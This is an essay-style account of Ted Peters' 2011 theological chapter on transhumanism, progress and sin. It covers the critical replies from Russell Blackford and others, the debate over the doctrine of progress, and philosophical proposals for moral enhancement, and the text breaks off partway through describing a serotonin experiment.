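# Ted Peters' "Progress and Provolution: Will Transhumanism Leave Sin Behind?" (2011)

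## Ted Peters, transhumanism and the 2011 chapter

"Progress and Provolution: Will Transhumanism Leave Sin Behind?" is a chapter by the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters in a collection of Christian essays on human enhancement, published by Georgetown University Press in September 2011. Enhancement means using technology to improve a human capacity beyond healthy functioning, rather than to treat disease. Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to extend human capacities and lifespan well beyond their present limits. Peters argues that people who acquire such powers will not stop doing wrong. He welcomes the prospect of longer lives and sharper minds, but thinks people will still use good things for bad ends because the fault lies in the human will. Theologians call this lasting condition sin. In the abstract of an earlier conference paper, *Perils and Promises in the Transhumanist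 Vision*, Peters wrote, "Progress will not cure us of sin. Only divine grace can do that." Grace is God's unearned help, which Lutherans teach is the only cure for sin.

### A Lutheran among geneticists

Peters has taught systematic theology, which sets out Christian doctrine as a connected whole, in Berkeley, California, since 1978. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists him as a clergy member of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America and records an unusual amount of work with biologists. From 1991 to 1995 he led a study of the theological questions that the human genome project raised, with a $450,000 grant from the US National Institutes of Health. He then sat on the ethics board of Geron, a company with its own stem-cell researchers, and from 2005 on a standards group of the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine. His books include *Sin: Radical Evil in Soul and Society* (1994)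 and *Playing God?* (1997), on genetic determinism and human freedom. By 2011 he had worked alongside geneticists and stem-cell researchers for twenty years, and he disagreed with transhumanists but did not oppose biotechnology as such.

In *How My Mind Has Not Changed, Yet Changed* (2024), Peters traces his distrust of progress to his student years, when he took up neo-orthodoxy, a twentieth-century Protestant school that insisted, against liberal optimism, on humanity's need of grace. His evidence was the two world wars, which Christians had fought largely against other Christians. In the same essay, he recalls campaigning for racial integration as a young pastor on the south side of Chicago in the early 1970s. He found that calling white people sinners who must repent only made them resist, while appealing to them as good people who would naturally want racial harmony worked much better.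 He kept the doctrine of sin anyway, because he thought it explained history better, even where it was less persuasive. The chapter on transhumanism uses the doctrine to explain what people will do with new powers. One could accept that explanation and still doubt that talk of sin is the best way to make people behave.

### What transhumanists hoped for

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, was among the movement's most careful writers. Bostrom described human nature as a "work-in-progress" that people can learn to remould, and hoped that the responsible use of science would one day make us posthuman, "beings with vastly greater capacities than present human beings have". In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), a paper that he had circulated in draft two years earlier, he gave the hope some numbers. There he defined a posthuman *condition*, a state of the world and not a kind of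 creature, and any one of six features is enough for it:

- a population of more than a trillion persons;
- a life expectancy above 500 years;
- a large share of people whose cognitive capacities lie more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum (about the distance between an average person and someone in the top two or three per cent, but starting from the cleverest human alive);
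- near-complete control over what one sees, hears and feels, for most people most of the time;
- psychological suffering as a rare event;
- any other change of comparable size.

Peters later reproduced this list to show where the transhumanists were heading. A theologian would notice that its five specific items concern numbers, length of life, ability, control and comfort, and that none concerns how people treat one another. A society in which a small clique ruled a trillion contented subjects would qualify. But Bostrom was defining a level of development, not a good society, so the omission doesn't prove that he had forgotten about wickedness.

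### The collection and the thesis

Ronald Cole-Turner, who held a chair in theology and ethics at Pittsburgh Theological Seminary, edited the volume, *Transhumanism and Transcendence*. It has 208 pages and thirteen chapters. The early chapters are historical. Michael Burdett presents Francis Bacon, the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov and the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin as Christian forerunners of transhumanism, and David Grumett also writes about Teilhard. Later contributors discuss cyborgs, gender, animals, ageing and the control of emotion. Peters' chapter is the fifth. The blog Enhancing Theology (2011), announcing the book that November, listed him among its established scholars and said that all of them raise criticisms of transhumanism.

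Karen Lebacqz, whose chapter comes directly before Peters', is more favourable to enhancement than he is. The two had written a book in defence of stem-cell research three years earlier. Filip Bardziński of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poland sets out her reasoning in a review of the volume, *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism* (2015). In her account, Christian theology tells how God creates the world, humanity falls into sin and God redeems it. The first two parts of this story suggest limits on human striving, while the third points to the new heaven and new earth of the Book of Revelation, where pain and death are no more. Lebacqz argues that "Redemption trumps Creation and Fall", and that Christians therefore have reason to embrace enhancements that remove pain, death and limits on human life. Later in the book, Brent Waters compares the transhumanist hope to two ancient heresies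 and thinks that Christians cannot adopt it at all.

Peters stands between them. According to Bardziński, Peters says he sympathizes with transhumanists because they embrace creativity and the desire to transform, which he regards as among God's most precious gifts. But the chapter's thesis, stated near its start on page 64, is that transhumanists lack "a realistic appreciation for the depth and pervasiveness" of sin. We "never lose our capacity to tarnish what is shiny", he adds, to undo what we have done and to corrupt what is pure.

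Peters' "never" means that no amount of improvement will remove this capacity. That is stronger than saying people will probably misuse some new technologies, which hardly anyone, transhumanists included, would find troubling. But the sentence is about "we humans", and a posthuman is by definition no longer human in the present sense, so a transhumanist could accept it and reply that our successors will be different. To answer this, Peters has to root sin in something posthumans would share with us. Bardziński's quotations suggest that he roots it in freedom, because whoever can choose the good can also choose evil.

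Lebacqz's position contradicts Peters' less than the slogans suggest. She asks what Christians may do, while he asks what they should expect from doing it. Someone can believe both that longer life is permissible and that it will leave people as quarrelsome as before. Peters seems to hold roughly that view. Bardziński reports that he accepts improvements that serve a long and healthy life but wants caution and severe limits elsewhere. The two do disagree about how much the promised end permits now. Lebacqz treats the absence of death in the holy city as a reason to start removing death, whereas Peters holds that sin is still at work in whoever removes it.

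Peters remained sympathetic to transhumanism after the 2011 chapter. In a short online statement, Peters (2020) called himself "a transhumanist sympathizer" with a critical eye, and in his article *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024) he again welcomes enhancement while staying realistic about original sin.

Peters made a similar argument in a separate essay, "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future: Will Technological Progress Get Us There?", which first appeared in the online magazine *The Global Spiral* in June 2008. His later writing on Patheos cites the essay by the date of its 2011 reprint in another volume. Bibliographies therefore date both the essay and the chapter to 2011, but the philosopher Russell Blackford's detailed reply, *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, responds to the essay, not the chapter.

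### Two futures and two immortalities

Peters' thesis relies on a distinction between two kinds of future, which he gives Latin names. *Futurum* is the future that grows out of present causes, including whatever people make. *Adventus*, literally an arrival, is the future that only God can bring. A paper for the Evangelical Theological Society traces the distinction to the German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann and his *Theology of Hope* (1964). Peters used it in the 2008 essay, as Blackford's reply shows, and explained it at more length in *H+ 2* (2022), a post for the religion website Patheos.

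In that explanation, technological progress is *futurum* at work, and so is everything transhumanists promise. The movement's website, as quoted by a reviewer for *Christian Scholar's Review*, declared the aim of making humanity's dreams "come true in this world" through rational thinking and without divine intervention. Peters holds that God is already opening each moment to possibilities that the past had not fixed, and that human inventors work within those possibilities, so *adventus* does not make their work pointless. Their achievements are real but penultimate, meaning that they belong to the time before the end, and it would be a mistake to expect them to bring about the end itself.

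Immortality is the clearest case. Transhumanists propose to achieve it either through radical life extension, which treats ageing as a disease that medicine can cure, or through cybernetic immortality, which would move the mind out of the body and into a computer. Both would prolong an existing life, whereas Christian resurrection is a gift that comes after death and transforms the person and the whole creation. Peters quotes the Catholic theologian Terence Nichols, for whom eternal life "can only be attained through and after death", so even postponing death indefinitely would not lead to it.

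He also borrows three arguments from the philosopher Benedikt Göcke. First, an enhanced body that never aged could still burn or drown. Second, under the second law of thermodynamics, the universe will eventually reach a state in which nothing can live, so no life inside it can be endless. Third, what matters before God is a life's moral quality and its response to God's call, not its length. The first two arguments need no theology, and they show that the technology could deliver a very long life but not immortality. They don't support belief in resurrection. The third carries weight only with someone who already thinks that lives answer to God, but it is the one that leads back to sin, because living to five hundred without a change of will only gives a person more time to do harm.

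According to Bardziński, Peters goes further in the chapter and says that transhumanists fail to notice the difference between technological and eschatological immortality (eschatology is the doctrine of the last things) because they dismiss religion. That seems too quick. An atheist can understand what Christians mean by resurrection, see that a longer life is something else, and want the longer life because he does not believe in resurrection.

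### Provolution

The word "provolution" in the title is also Moltmann's. He was in the United States from September 1967 to April 1968, and the lectures he gave there became the book *Religion, Revolution and the Future*, according to the theology blog The PostBarthian. Peters took the word from that book and used it in *Futures: Human and Divine* (1978) and in a 1984 essay. He then built a programme on it in his doctrine textbook, *God: The World's Future*, first published in 1992.

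As Peters retells it there, Moltmann complained that churches plan in words that begin with *re-*, such as revolution, return, renewal, revival and reformation, which all refer back to something lost. "Provolution" is change that a hoped-for future draws forward. In it, Moltmann wrote, "the human dream turned forward" meets the new possibility of the future and begins to direct both human history and the evolution of nature. Taken alone, that could be a motto for transhumanists, who want to take charge of evolution.

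The difference lies in where the vision comes from. Peters starts from God's promise of a coming kingdom, which Christians believe has already appeared, ahead of time, in the resurrection of Jesus; he calls such an advance appearance a prolepsis. Ethics then works backwards from the promised end. If there will be no war in God's future, why have war now? Since that question does not settle any particular policy, Peters adds seven "provolutionary" principles, intended to bridge the gap between the command to love and the decisions people have to take. Each opens, in his wording, with a verb in *pro-*, such as "project" or "protect". In plainer terms, Christians should:

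1. hold up a picture of the new world that God has promised;
2. encourage people to think of the whole earth as one community;
3. look after the interests of later generations;
4. treat every person as an end and never merely as a means;
5. keep what people need apart from what they only want;
6. join forces with anyone who shares part of the vision;
7. declare their trust in God openly.

Under the third heading, Peters makes a concrete proposal about nuclear waste, including plutonium that by his figures stays dangerous for 250,000 years. He suggests using present profits to endow a fund that would maintain the dumps for centuries. He also anticipates the suspicion that people who plan the kingdom will think they are building it. He denies any "hidden Pelagian agenda", Pelagianism being the ancient teaching that human beings can perfect themselves. For Peters, human action of this kind responds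 to God's promise but does not fulfil it. He therefore warns against identifying any political system, or even the church, with the kingdom of God, because he thinks that confusion leads to totalitarianism.

How Peters applies the word to transhumanism in 2011 is less certain. Bardziński gives the chapter's argument without explaining the word, so its meaning has to come from the earlier book. On that reading, Peters contrasts progress, in which people build a future out of what they already have, with provolution, in which they work towards a future that God has promised and will complete. The two may look alike from outside, since a Christian and a transhumanist can pay for the same research into ageing, and a modest transhumanist can hold plans as provisionally as Peters wants Christians to hold theirs. The Christian and the transhumanist differ in what they expect when the research succeeds,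 and there Peters' case rests on his claim that history and nature do not tend towards the good on their own.

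## The case from transhumanist texts, biology and history

Much of Peters' argument about progress requires no belief in God, so an atheist can check it, and one did. Russell Blackford, who calls himself "an outspoken atheist" and has mixed feelings about the transhumanist label, answered the 2008 essay and laid out its reasoning step by step. He wrote before the 2011 chapter appeared, so his objections touch the chapter only where it repeats the essay. It does seem to repeat the complaints about progress and about evolutionary ethics, since Bardziński reports both from the chapter. In a slightly reworded form of Blackford's reconstruction, the argument is:

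1. Transhumanists expect the posthuman future to grow out of the present by natural causes (*futurum*), without any act of God.
2. That expectation depends on a doctrine of progress, the belief that nature, technology or history tends of itself towards the better.
3. The doctrine of progress is false.
4. So the expectation is naive.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise. Blackford accepts that most transhumanist thinkers probably believe it, and sees nothing odd in thinking that the future comes from the present. The conclusion goes slightly beyond the premises, because a person can be wrong without being naive. To justify calling transhumanists naive, Peters has to show that they should have known better, which is partly the purpose of his evidence from biology.

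### Who said "inevitable"?

Peters bases his picture of the movement largely on two writers. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, forecast in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that machine intelligence would overtake ours and direct its own development by about 2045. Simon Young published *Designer Evolution: A Transhumanist Manifesto* a year later. Blackford confirms that much of the 2008 essay was about these two. Peters quotes both men in a later article, *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019). Young calls the advance of human evolution through biotechnology "not only possible, but inevitable". Kurzweil also calls strong AI, meaning AI at human level and beyond, "inevitable", and adds that it will "necessarily" surpass us. Peters concludes that both men rely on evolution to carry us forward.

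Young's sentence supports that reading, but Kurzweil's supports it less well, because he bases his forecast there on the study of the brain, research on algorithms and the exponential growth of computing power. One can judge that forecast without any opinion about Darwin. Elsewhere in the book, though, Kurzweil says that the purpose of the universe is "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge", and he expects the new technologies to overcome hunger and poverty. So he held the doctrine of progress, even if his argument for strong AI doesn't depend on it.

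Blackford replies that neither man speaks for the movement, because Young's book has "no general acceptance" among transhumanists and Kurzweil is a "fellow-traveler". Max More, who gave the word "transhumanism" its modern sense, says that Kurzweil "definitely resists the label" (*H+: True Transhumanism*, a companion reply to another critic). Blackford objects to critics who combine a few authors' views into one creed, refute it and claim to have refuted transhumanism.

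That is a fair complaint about method, but two writers sympathetic to transhumanism gave Peters more support on the facts than Blackford did. Verdoux (2009), in *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, found the literature "saturated" with talk of technology-driven progress, and said that most transhumanists accept it as a "central dogma". James Hughes (2010), who sat on the board of Humanity+, the movement's main organisation, traced the belief in *Problems of Transhumanism* to Enlightenment thinkers such as the Marquis de Condorcet. Condorcet's last book, published in 1795, predicted that human progress would never reverse while the earth kept its place in the universe. Hughes thought that few groups still trust in inevitable progress, but that the transhumanist community is one "where many still have such a faith".

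Hughes also recorded a good deal of doubt. More had made "perpetual progress" a principle of his version of transhumanism, but he meant it as a goal. In 2002 he called a rapid shift to posthumanity highly likely but not inevitable, since people might destroy themselves with biological weapons or turn against change. Expectations cooled further after the dot-com crash of 2000. In 2009, at Nick Bostrom's urging, the board of Humanity+ adopted a new version of the Transhumanist Declaration, which warns of serious risks and states that "not all change is progress".

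Bostrom had suggested replacing "progress" with the neutral phrase "technological development". He wrote that it is "far from a conceptual truth" that greater technological capability makes things go better. Verdoux quotes this from *The Future of Humanity*, which also contains the list of posthuman conditions Peters later reproduced. Peters therefore took his description of the posthuman future from a paper in which Bostrom rejects the doctrine of progress that Peters thought transhumanists needed to reach that future.

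Neither Verdoux nor Hughes surveyed anyone, so their "most" and "many" are the impressions of well-placed observers. Judging by their accounts, belief in guaranteed progress was probably common among transhumanists when Peters wrote, but leading members had publicly rejected it before his chapter came out.

### Evolution without a direction

Peters first argues from biology that the doctrine is false. In a passage Bardziński quotes from pages 78 and 79 of the chapter, Peters cites Ernst Mayr, Stephen Jay Gould and Francisco Ayala as leading evolutionary theorists who reject the idea that progress is "built into the process of evolutionary change".

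Organisms vary, and they pass some of their differences on to their offspring. In a given environment some variants leave more offspring than others, so their traits spread. Natural selection favors traits only relative to the current environment, and environments change. A thick coat that helps in an ice age becomes a hindrance when the climate warms. Fish that live in dark caves have lost their eyes, and they are better adapted there in the only sense that matters for natural selection, which is leaving more offspring. Thomas Henry Huxley wrote in 1888, in a passage that Hughes quotes, that conditions determine whether the changes go "upward or downward".

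Gould's well-known explanation for the apparent climb from bacteria to human beings is that life began about as simple as it could be, so it could vary only toward greater complexity. Some lineages became more complex without anything pushing them that way, while bacteria went on flourishing. Even Darwin was not always careful on this point, and Hughes quotes him as expecting bodies and minds to "progress towards perfection".

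Three years before the chapter, Blackford gave much the same account of the biology in a defence of transhumanism. He held that evolution has no inbuilt direction and that later organisms need not be better than earlier ones. He allows that some transhumanists may have got this wrong, but he thinks the case for enhancement does not depend on the mistake. It requires only that people value greater capacities, on reflection, and have a realistic prospect of acquiring them.

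One can go further than Blackford does, because evolution's blindness is part of More's argument for enhancement. He describes transhumanism as an attempt to improve on nature's "mindless 'design'", and there would be less reason to take over from evolution if it could be trusted to make us better. Mayr, Gould and Ayala therefore offer good evidence against Kurzweil's purposeful universe, but not against More's position.

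Peters draws a second objection from evolution. According to Bardziński, Peters says in the chapter that transhumanist ethics is caught between "survival of the fittest", in both its biological and economic forms, and an altruistic hope for a better future. Blackford reports a similar passage in the 2008 essay, where Peters said that transhumanists take their moral claims from values implicit in Darwinian evolution and yet look forward to a benevolent community, unlike the nineteenth-century Social Darwinists, who drew much harsher lessons from evolution. If our values come from a process in which the fitter replace the less fit, it is hard to see why posthumans should look after the rest of us.

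Blackford answers that no such lesson can be drawn from nature: "The process of evolution simply is." How people should behave does not follow from facts about which organisms leave descendants, and David Hume pointed out that anyone who moves from "is" to "ought" must explain the step. Evolution also seems to have left human beings with sympathy as well as self-interest, even sympathy for suffering animals. A person can consistently restrain an inherited impulse for the sake of a value he endorses on reflection. Blackford adds that a transhumanist who did derive morality from evolution would deserve criticism, but he could not see that Young had done so.

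This removes the contradiction for anyone who does not take their values from evolution. It does not address the economic half of Peters' worry. If companies and states compete to develop enhancements, that competition may determine who gets them and on what terms, however benevolent the people who first hoped for them were. But that is a practical problem about markets and power, and it would exist whatever transhumanists believed about Darwin.

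### Progress in history

The doctrine of progress could be true of human history even if it is false of nature, since people have aims and can pass on what they learn. Peters mainly cites the two world wars as evidence against it. Verdoux made a fuller case in three parts.

Verdoux took from Bostrom a list of 23 kinds of catastrophe that could destroy intelligent life or permanently cripple its prospects, most of them products of technology. Before 1945 there were only one or two, chiefly the impact of a large asteroid or comet. Verdoux also cited expert estimates, such as the philosopher John Leslie's 30 per cent chance of extinction within 500 years and the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent within this century. I would not put much weight on these numbers, because the count depends on how finely one divides the dangers, and the probabilities are guesses, as Verdoux admits.

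Another part of the case is that people telling the history of technology count the problems that inventions solved and forget how many of them earlier inventions had caused. Kurzweil, for instance, imagines microscopic police robots that would stop other microscopic robots from consuming the living world as they copied themselves. If the police robots worked, they would restore, at great expense, the safety we have today without the dangerous robots, yet they would look like a triumph.

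Kurzweil contrasts modern comfort with the short, poor and sickly lives of a couple of centuries ago. Verdoux replies with anthropological evidence from Mark Cohen's *Health and the Rise of Civilization* (1989), which argues that human health declined after the invention of farming and did not clearly recover until the twentieth century. On Cohen's evidence, the townspeople of Europe between the fourteenth and eighteenth centuries may have been among the worst fed and shortest lived in history, which would mean Kurzweil measured progress from one of the lowest points in human health.

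This is the best of the three arguments, because a decline that lasted some twelve thousand years refutes a law of steady improvement. It does not refute a transhumanist who claims only that modern medicine has done well and could do better. Cohen himself accepts that health improved in the twentieth century, mostly for the better-off people of industrial countries. Still, Peters' third premise, that neither biology nor history guarantees progress, holds.

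### A man-made future without a doctrine of progress

The argument fails at its second premise, that anyone who expects a man-made posthuman future must believe in progress. Blackford points out that the idea of a radically different future is only a few centuries old, and that people came to it by seeing new knowledge and machines change how they lived, which did not require them to think the changes were good. Someone can believe that humans will create the future and still fear that it will be dreadful. Transhumanists are committed at most to the possibility of enhancement, and they can accept that enhancement may never arrive or may bring great dangers.

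Verdoux, a transhumanist, fitted this description by 2009. Verdoux rejected progress and expected the future to be dangerous, but still argued that we ought to pursue enhancement, a position called "rational capitulationism". The argument is that enhancement technologies make it more likely that we will destroy ourselves, but the alternatives make it even more likely. A ban on genetic engineering would need the agreement of every capable country, and because the knowledge and equipment are already widespread, it would drive the work underground to amateurs. A return to hunting and gathering would require society to collapse, which would cause enormous suffering. Verdoux gives no figures for this comparison, and one may well doubt it, but the position is not naive about progress.

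Peters' argument conflates three claims that a transhumanist might make: that posthumans *could* come from our technology, that they *will*, and that the result will be *better*. The first needs only some science, and the second needs confidence in a forecast. Only the third needs the doctrine of progress, and only when someone holds it simply because that is the way the world is going. According to a one-line summary on the Metanexus site, apparently of Peters' essay, transhumanists assume that "the direction is set" and that technology need only increase the speed. Some do, including Kurzweil and Young if Peters quotes them fairly, and the argument succeeds against them. It fails against transhumanism in general and barely applies to Bostrom, More and Verdoux.

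In his short 2020 statement, Peters made a milder claim that is easier to defend. He wrote that transhumanists "risk becoming unrealistic" when they think technology can overcome every human trouble.

### Viruses, self-interest and "trite truths"

Peters also called transhumanists naive about people. In the 2008 essay he said that they failed to reckon with "the human proclivity to turn good into evil". His example was the computer virus, which someone writes "with one sole purpose, namely, to destroy". He took it as a sign of "something at work in the human mind". He also thought that individuals and corporations would inevitably use new technologies for their own ends. Kamil Szymański, who reviewed the reprinted essay in Polish in *Najgroźniejsza idea na świecie?* (2015), reports a political form of the worry, that enhancement might become an instrument of tyranny and give posthumans power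 over everyone else.

Blackford was not persuaded by Peters' example of computer viruses. He replied that most computer users never write one and regard those who do as pests. Some malicious people are far worse than hackers, but the malicious are a small minority, and he thought Peters had overlooked how strongly people are inclined to sympathy, cooperation and compromise. He found the point about self-interest stronger, but denied that acting in one's own interest is wrong in itself. Mostly self-interested people, he argued, can live together well enough under fair rules that most of them follow most of the time. He said Peters had given no good reason to think that using future technologies would typically break such rules.

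Blackford is surely right about the typical person, but the danger could come from a few unusual people. One virus writer can damage a great many computers, and if someone working with engineered germs could do the same kind of widespread damage, it would be little comfort that such people are rare. Peters came closer to this point in his 2009 conference abstract, where he wrote that as technology advances, so does the human capacity for "graffiti, sabotage, domination, war, and destruction". Blackford's reply does not refute this version of the argument, but it shows only that a few people could do more harm than before. Peters still needs the doctrine of sin to show that something is wrong with everybody's will.

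Blackford's other response was that transhumanists already know all this. He listed six "trite truths" about technology, and the fifth was Peters' point that some people will use new technologies out of malice and most will use them out of self-interest. The first four came from an essay by the philosopher Don Ihde: technologies involve trade-offs, people find unexpected uses for them, implants are imperfect and wear out, and forecasts are unreliable. The sixth was that science fiction is one useful way to think about the future. Blackford suggested that if transhumanist manifestos leave such things out, it is because they are obvious. He could cite Bostrom's 2002 article on how humanity might become extinct, and More even complained that transhumanists' emphasis on risk "has gone too far".

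That is good evidence that they had heard of the dangers, but they varied in how much weight they gave them. Bostrom made a career of studying catastrophe, while Kurzweil, according to Hughes, gave "little weight" to predictions that superintelligent machines might turn out badly for us. The exchange between Peters and Blackford does not establish how much weight would be enough.

Peters and Blackford hardly differed on what to do. Peters wanted researchers in genetics and nanotechnology to go ahead while keeping "constant watchfulness" for destructive uses. Blackford called this "a perfectly sensible view" and said that he shared it, in a shorter response published in July 2008 by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where he was a fellow. He argued that since a transhumanist could say the same, it "can't be a critique of the transhumanist movement". That doesn't follow,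 because Verdoux and Hughes both supported transhumanism and still criticised beliefs that they thought most or many transhumanists held.

### Does religion stand in the way?

Peters and Blackford did disagree about what churches would do. In the 2008 essay, Peters told transhumanists they were mistaken to expect religion to obstruct them. He said that Christian theology looks forward to the new, citing God's promises "I am about to do a new thing" (Isaiah 43:19) and "See, I am making all things new" (Revelation 21:5). He added that Christian hospitals use advanced technology every day. In his view, a theologian would criticise transhumanists for expecting technology to achieve a transformation that only God can bring about, rather than out of a wish to protect the past.

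Blackford found this "disingenuous". He replied that nobody denies Christians hope for transformation, and that even the strictest fundamentalist expects to be born again. But he said this does not mean church leaders will approve of drugs or implants that raise human capacities. His two historical examples were religious opposition to anaesthesia and to the contraceptive pill. For contraception he could point to *Humanae Vitae*, the 1968 papal letter, and to a Catholic prohibition that was still in force. He cited nothing for anaesthesia, so that example is weaker. He also suspected that some secular-sounding arguments, such as the philosopher Michael Sandel's appeal to life as a gift, make little sense without religious assumptions.

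Blackford's argument is stronger, because transhumanists were asking a political question. They wanted to know which religious views would influence the law, and Peters explained which view he thought correct without surveying what theologians or churches actually held. His own book on stem cells, written with Karen Lebacqz, also weakens his case, because its subtitle, *Why Christians Should Support Stem Cell Research*, implies that many Christians do not. Bardziński describes the Catholic Church as generally rejecting transhumanism, while Cole-Turner's collection shows other Christians, including Peters, ready to accept some enhancement. A transhumanist could reasonably have counted on Peters as an ally and still expected opposition from other Christians.

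## The case from the doctrine of sin, and the challenge of moral enhancement

Biology and history show that nothing guarantees a better future, but not that people with greater powers must go on misusing them. Peters turns to Christian doctrine to support this stronger claim.

### A fault in the will

Peters mostly uses "sin" to mean a lasting condition of the will, rather than the individual thefts or lies that come from it. On this view, no gain in power removes sin, because power extends what people can do without changing what they want. For example, a burglar who gets a faster car still wants to steal and can now reach more houses.

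In the chapter, Peters draws on Reinhold Niebuhr, the American Protestant theologian who wrote *The Nature and Destiny of Man* (1941). Niebuhr thought progress was ambiguous. In a passage that Bardziński quotes, Peters traces this ambiguity to human freedom, which always includes "the potential to choose evil and chaos" as well as good. A biologist who learns to edit genomes can use much of the same knowledge to cure an inherited disease or to make a germ more deadly.

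That explains why enhancement would not abolish wrongdoing so long as the enhanced stay free. But freedom only makes evil possible, whereas Peters describes sin as something already wrong with everyone. Freedom alone can't make that fault permanent either, since Christians have traditionally believed that the redeemed in heaven will be free and will not sin. Peters needs a further premise, that human wills are already bent, and he says that Christians learn it from scripture and from history.

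Peters states the argument most clearly in his 2019 article, which compares transhumanism with Gnosticism, a family of ancient religious movements that taught salvation through knowledge. He says transhumanists look to intelligence for salvation as the Gnostics looked to knowledge. Christians answered the Gnostics that sin, not ignorance, estranges people from God and one another, and Peters gives transhumanists the same answer: "The human problem is in the will, not the mind." He argues that people who know everything they need to know can still choose evil, so greater intelligence would bring only "increased opportunity for perversion, exploitation, and violence". He also expects people to use machines for bad ends, as they do their own intelligence.

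Some of the article's remarks about machines are out of date. Peters wrote that no computer could handle words whose meaning depends on context, which language models now do routinely, and he denied that machines should be called intelligent at all. His argument doesn't depend on either remark, because if intelligence in the service of a bad will is dangerous, more capable machines increase the danger.

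Peters also ranks love above intelligence, and says that more love would bring more compassion and peace at any level of intelligence. That is doubtful, because a devoted parent with a false belief about medicine can kill a child. The British bioethicist John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that racism, too, usually rests on false beliefs, and that education, law and public disapproval have reduced it dramatically in a hundred years. If he is right, ignorance causes some of the evil that Peters attributes to the will. Peters can accept this, since his argument requires only that some wrongdoing would continue even with full knowledge. Harris himself says that we are "lamentably bad" at doing what we know we should.

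### A prediction and a doctrine

Peters usually conflates the prediction that enhanced people will still sometimes do wrong with the doctrine that only God's grace can cure the will.

The prediction is almost certainly true of people who merely live longer or think faster. Blackford counted much the same point among his trite truths, and in his IEET post he wrote that Peters could have based similar claims on "purely secular considerations". He is right, since a historian or a police officer could make the same prediction.

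The doctrine of sin goes further because it attributes the fault to everyone. Blackford, who does not count self-interest as a sin, objects in his Metanexus reply that society would be impossible if people were as sinful as Peters suggests.

That objection is too quick, because the Augsburg Confession of 1530, the Lutherans' founding statement of belief, allows that people without grace have some freedom to live decently and keep the law. What they can't do unaided is love and trust God. A Lutheran therefore expects courts and markets to work tolerably well among sinners. But if the doctrine is as compatible with a decent society as with a violent one, nobody can confirm it by watching how people behave, and Peters' appeal to history carries less weight than he gives it.

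The claim about grace is even harder to test. If a healed will is one that trusts God, then almost by definition no drug or implant could produce it. People's conduct can't test the claim either, since Lutherans hold that forgiven people remain sinners until they die. The comparison with technology is therefore uneven, because Peters faults enhancement for not removing sin but doesn't expect grace to remove it in this life.

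### Technology aimed at motives

Near the end of the 2019 article, Peters writes that neither artificial intelligence nor amplified human intelligence can transform the will. In the next paragraph he writes, "No technological enhancement can heal this rift." The second claim is much broader, and he has argued only for the first. Someone could try to improve people's motives directly with drugs, genetics or other technology, which philosophers call moral enhancement. Several philosophers had published proposals for it before the chapter appeared, though not in answer to Peters, and Bardziński reports no reply to them in the chapter.

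The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu begin from a worry that Peters shares. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools and has not caught up with weapons that can devastate the planet. It is also easier to harm people than to help them. Most drivers could kill several people any day by steering into a crowd, but few will ever have the chance to save as many. Persson and Savulescu compare a life to a house of cards, which stands only while nearly all its cards stay in place, so removing one can bring it down. They fear that as destructive technology spreads, a few malicious people could make worthwhile life on earth impossible forever. They think moral education alone will probably not prevent this, so they want urgent research into biological ways of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice.

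So they and Peters agree that power has outgrown goodness. Peters concludes that people need grace, while they conclude that scientists should work on goodness too. But in a passage Harris quotes from their first paper on the subject, they said that biomedical treatment could in practice affect moral dispositions "only to a very small extent".

In *Enhancing genetic virtue*, first printed in 2009, the philosopher Mark Walker (2016) proposes to start with genes. He treats virtues as enduring patterns of behaviour, like other personality traits, and argues that they probably have a partly genetic basis, as those traits do. He wants philosophers, psychologists and geneticists to look for the genes involved and eventually use them to enhance virtue. The *Introduction* (2016) to a journal forum on the idea gives truthfulness, justice and caring as examples of virtues.

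Walker's reason is close to Peters' diagnosis. He thinks that some evil, in a generic rather than a religious sense, comes from human nature, and he hopes that people can alter the part of their nature that produces it. In his rejoinder to the forum, *In defense of the Genetic Virtue Program*, he admits that most contributors were unsympathetic, "to put it mildly". The theologian Gideon Lee answered him in terms that Peters might have used. In *Born Human Again* (2021), a dissertation for a Southern Baptist seminary, Lee titles a section of his reply "Only Enhancement, Never Holiness".

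Harris objects that moral enhancement threatens freedom. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says he made human beings "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that if a treatment made it impossible to do wrong, doing right would no longer be a choice. In his words, "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He also doubts that any drug could weaken only the bad emotions. Strong aversion is bad when it is directed at people of another race, but feeling it toward someone who tortures your friends is part of having morals at all. He prefers education and general improvements in thinking.

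Persson and Savulescu answer the point about freedom with a dilemma. If we can be free even when causes fully determine our choices, then a treatment that causes people to choose well more often takes no freedom away. If freedom instead requires choices that nothing fully determines, then no treatment can fully determine them, and people remain free to fall. The second argument is weaker, because a treatment might destroy that kind of freedom rather than be limited by it. But Persson and Savulescu also point out that thoroughly decent people already find some acts unthinkable, and nobody considers them robots.

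In his 2024 article, Peters largely endorses Göcke's proposal for a moderate transhumanism, which rules out any enhancement that conflicts with people's freedom as moral agents. This puts him close to Harris on this point, but he doesn't share Harris's belief that people have the strength to do right on their own. Peters also believes that grace changes what people want without taking away their freedom. Whatever keeps them free under grace could presumably keep them free under a drug that only inclined the will. One could reply for Peters that grace addresses a person's understanding while a drug bypasses it. But Lutherans like Peters baptise infants, so they can't think that grace always depends on understanding.

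### What drugs have done so far

Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, ran one of the more careful experiments on this question. They gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 30 milligrams of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity in the brain. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had received which. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The volunteer always received the money, but the mildly painful shocks were meant for the volunteer in half the trials and for an anonymous stranger in the other half. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

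They fitted the choices to a formula. Apart from a correction for people's dislike of losses, it gives the value of taking the more painful option as

(1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks,

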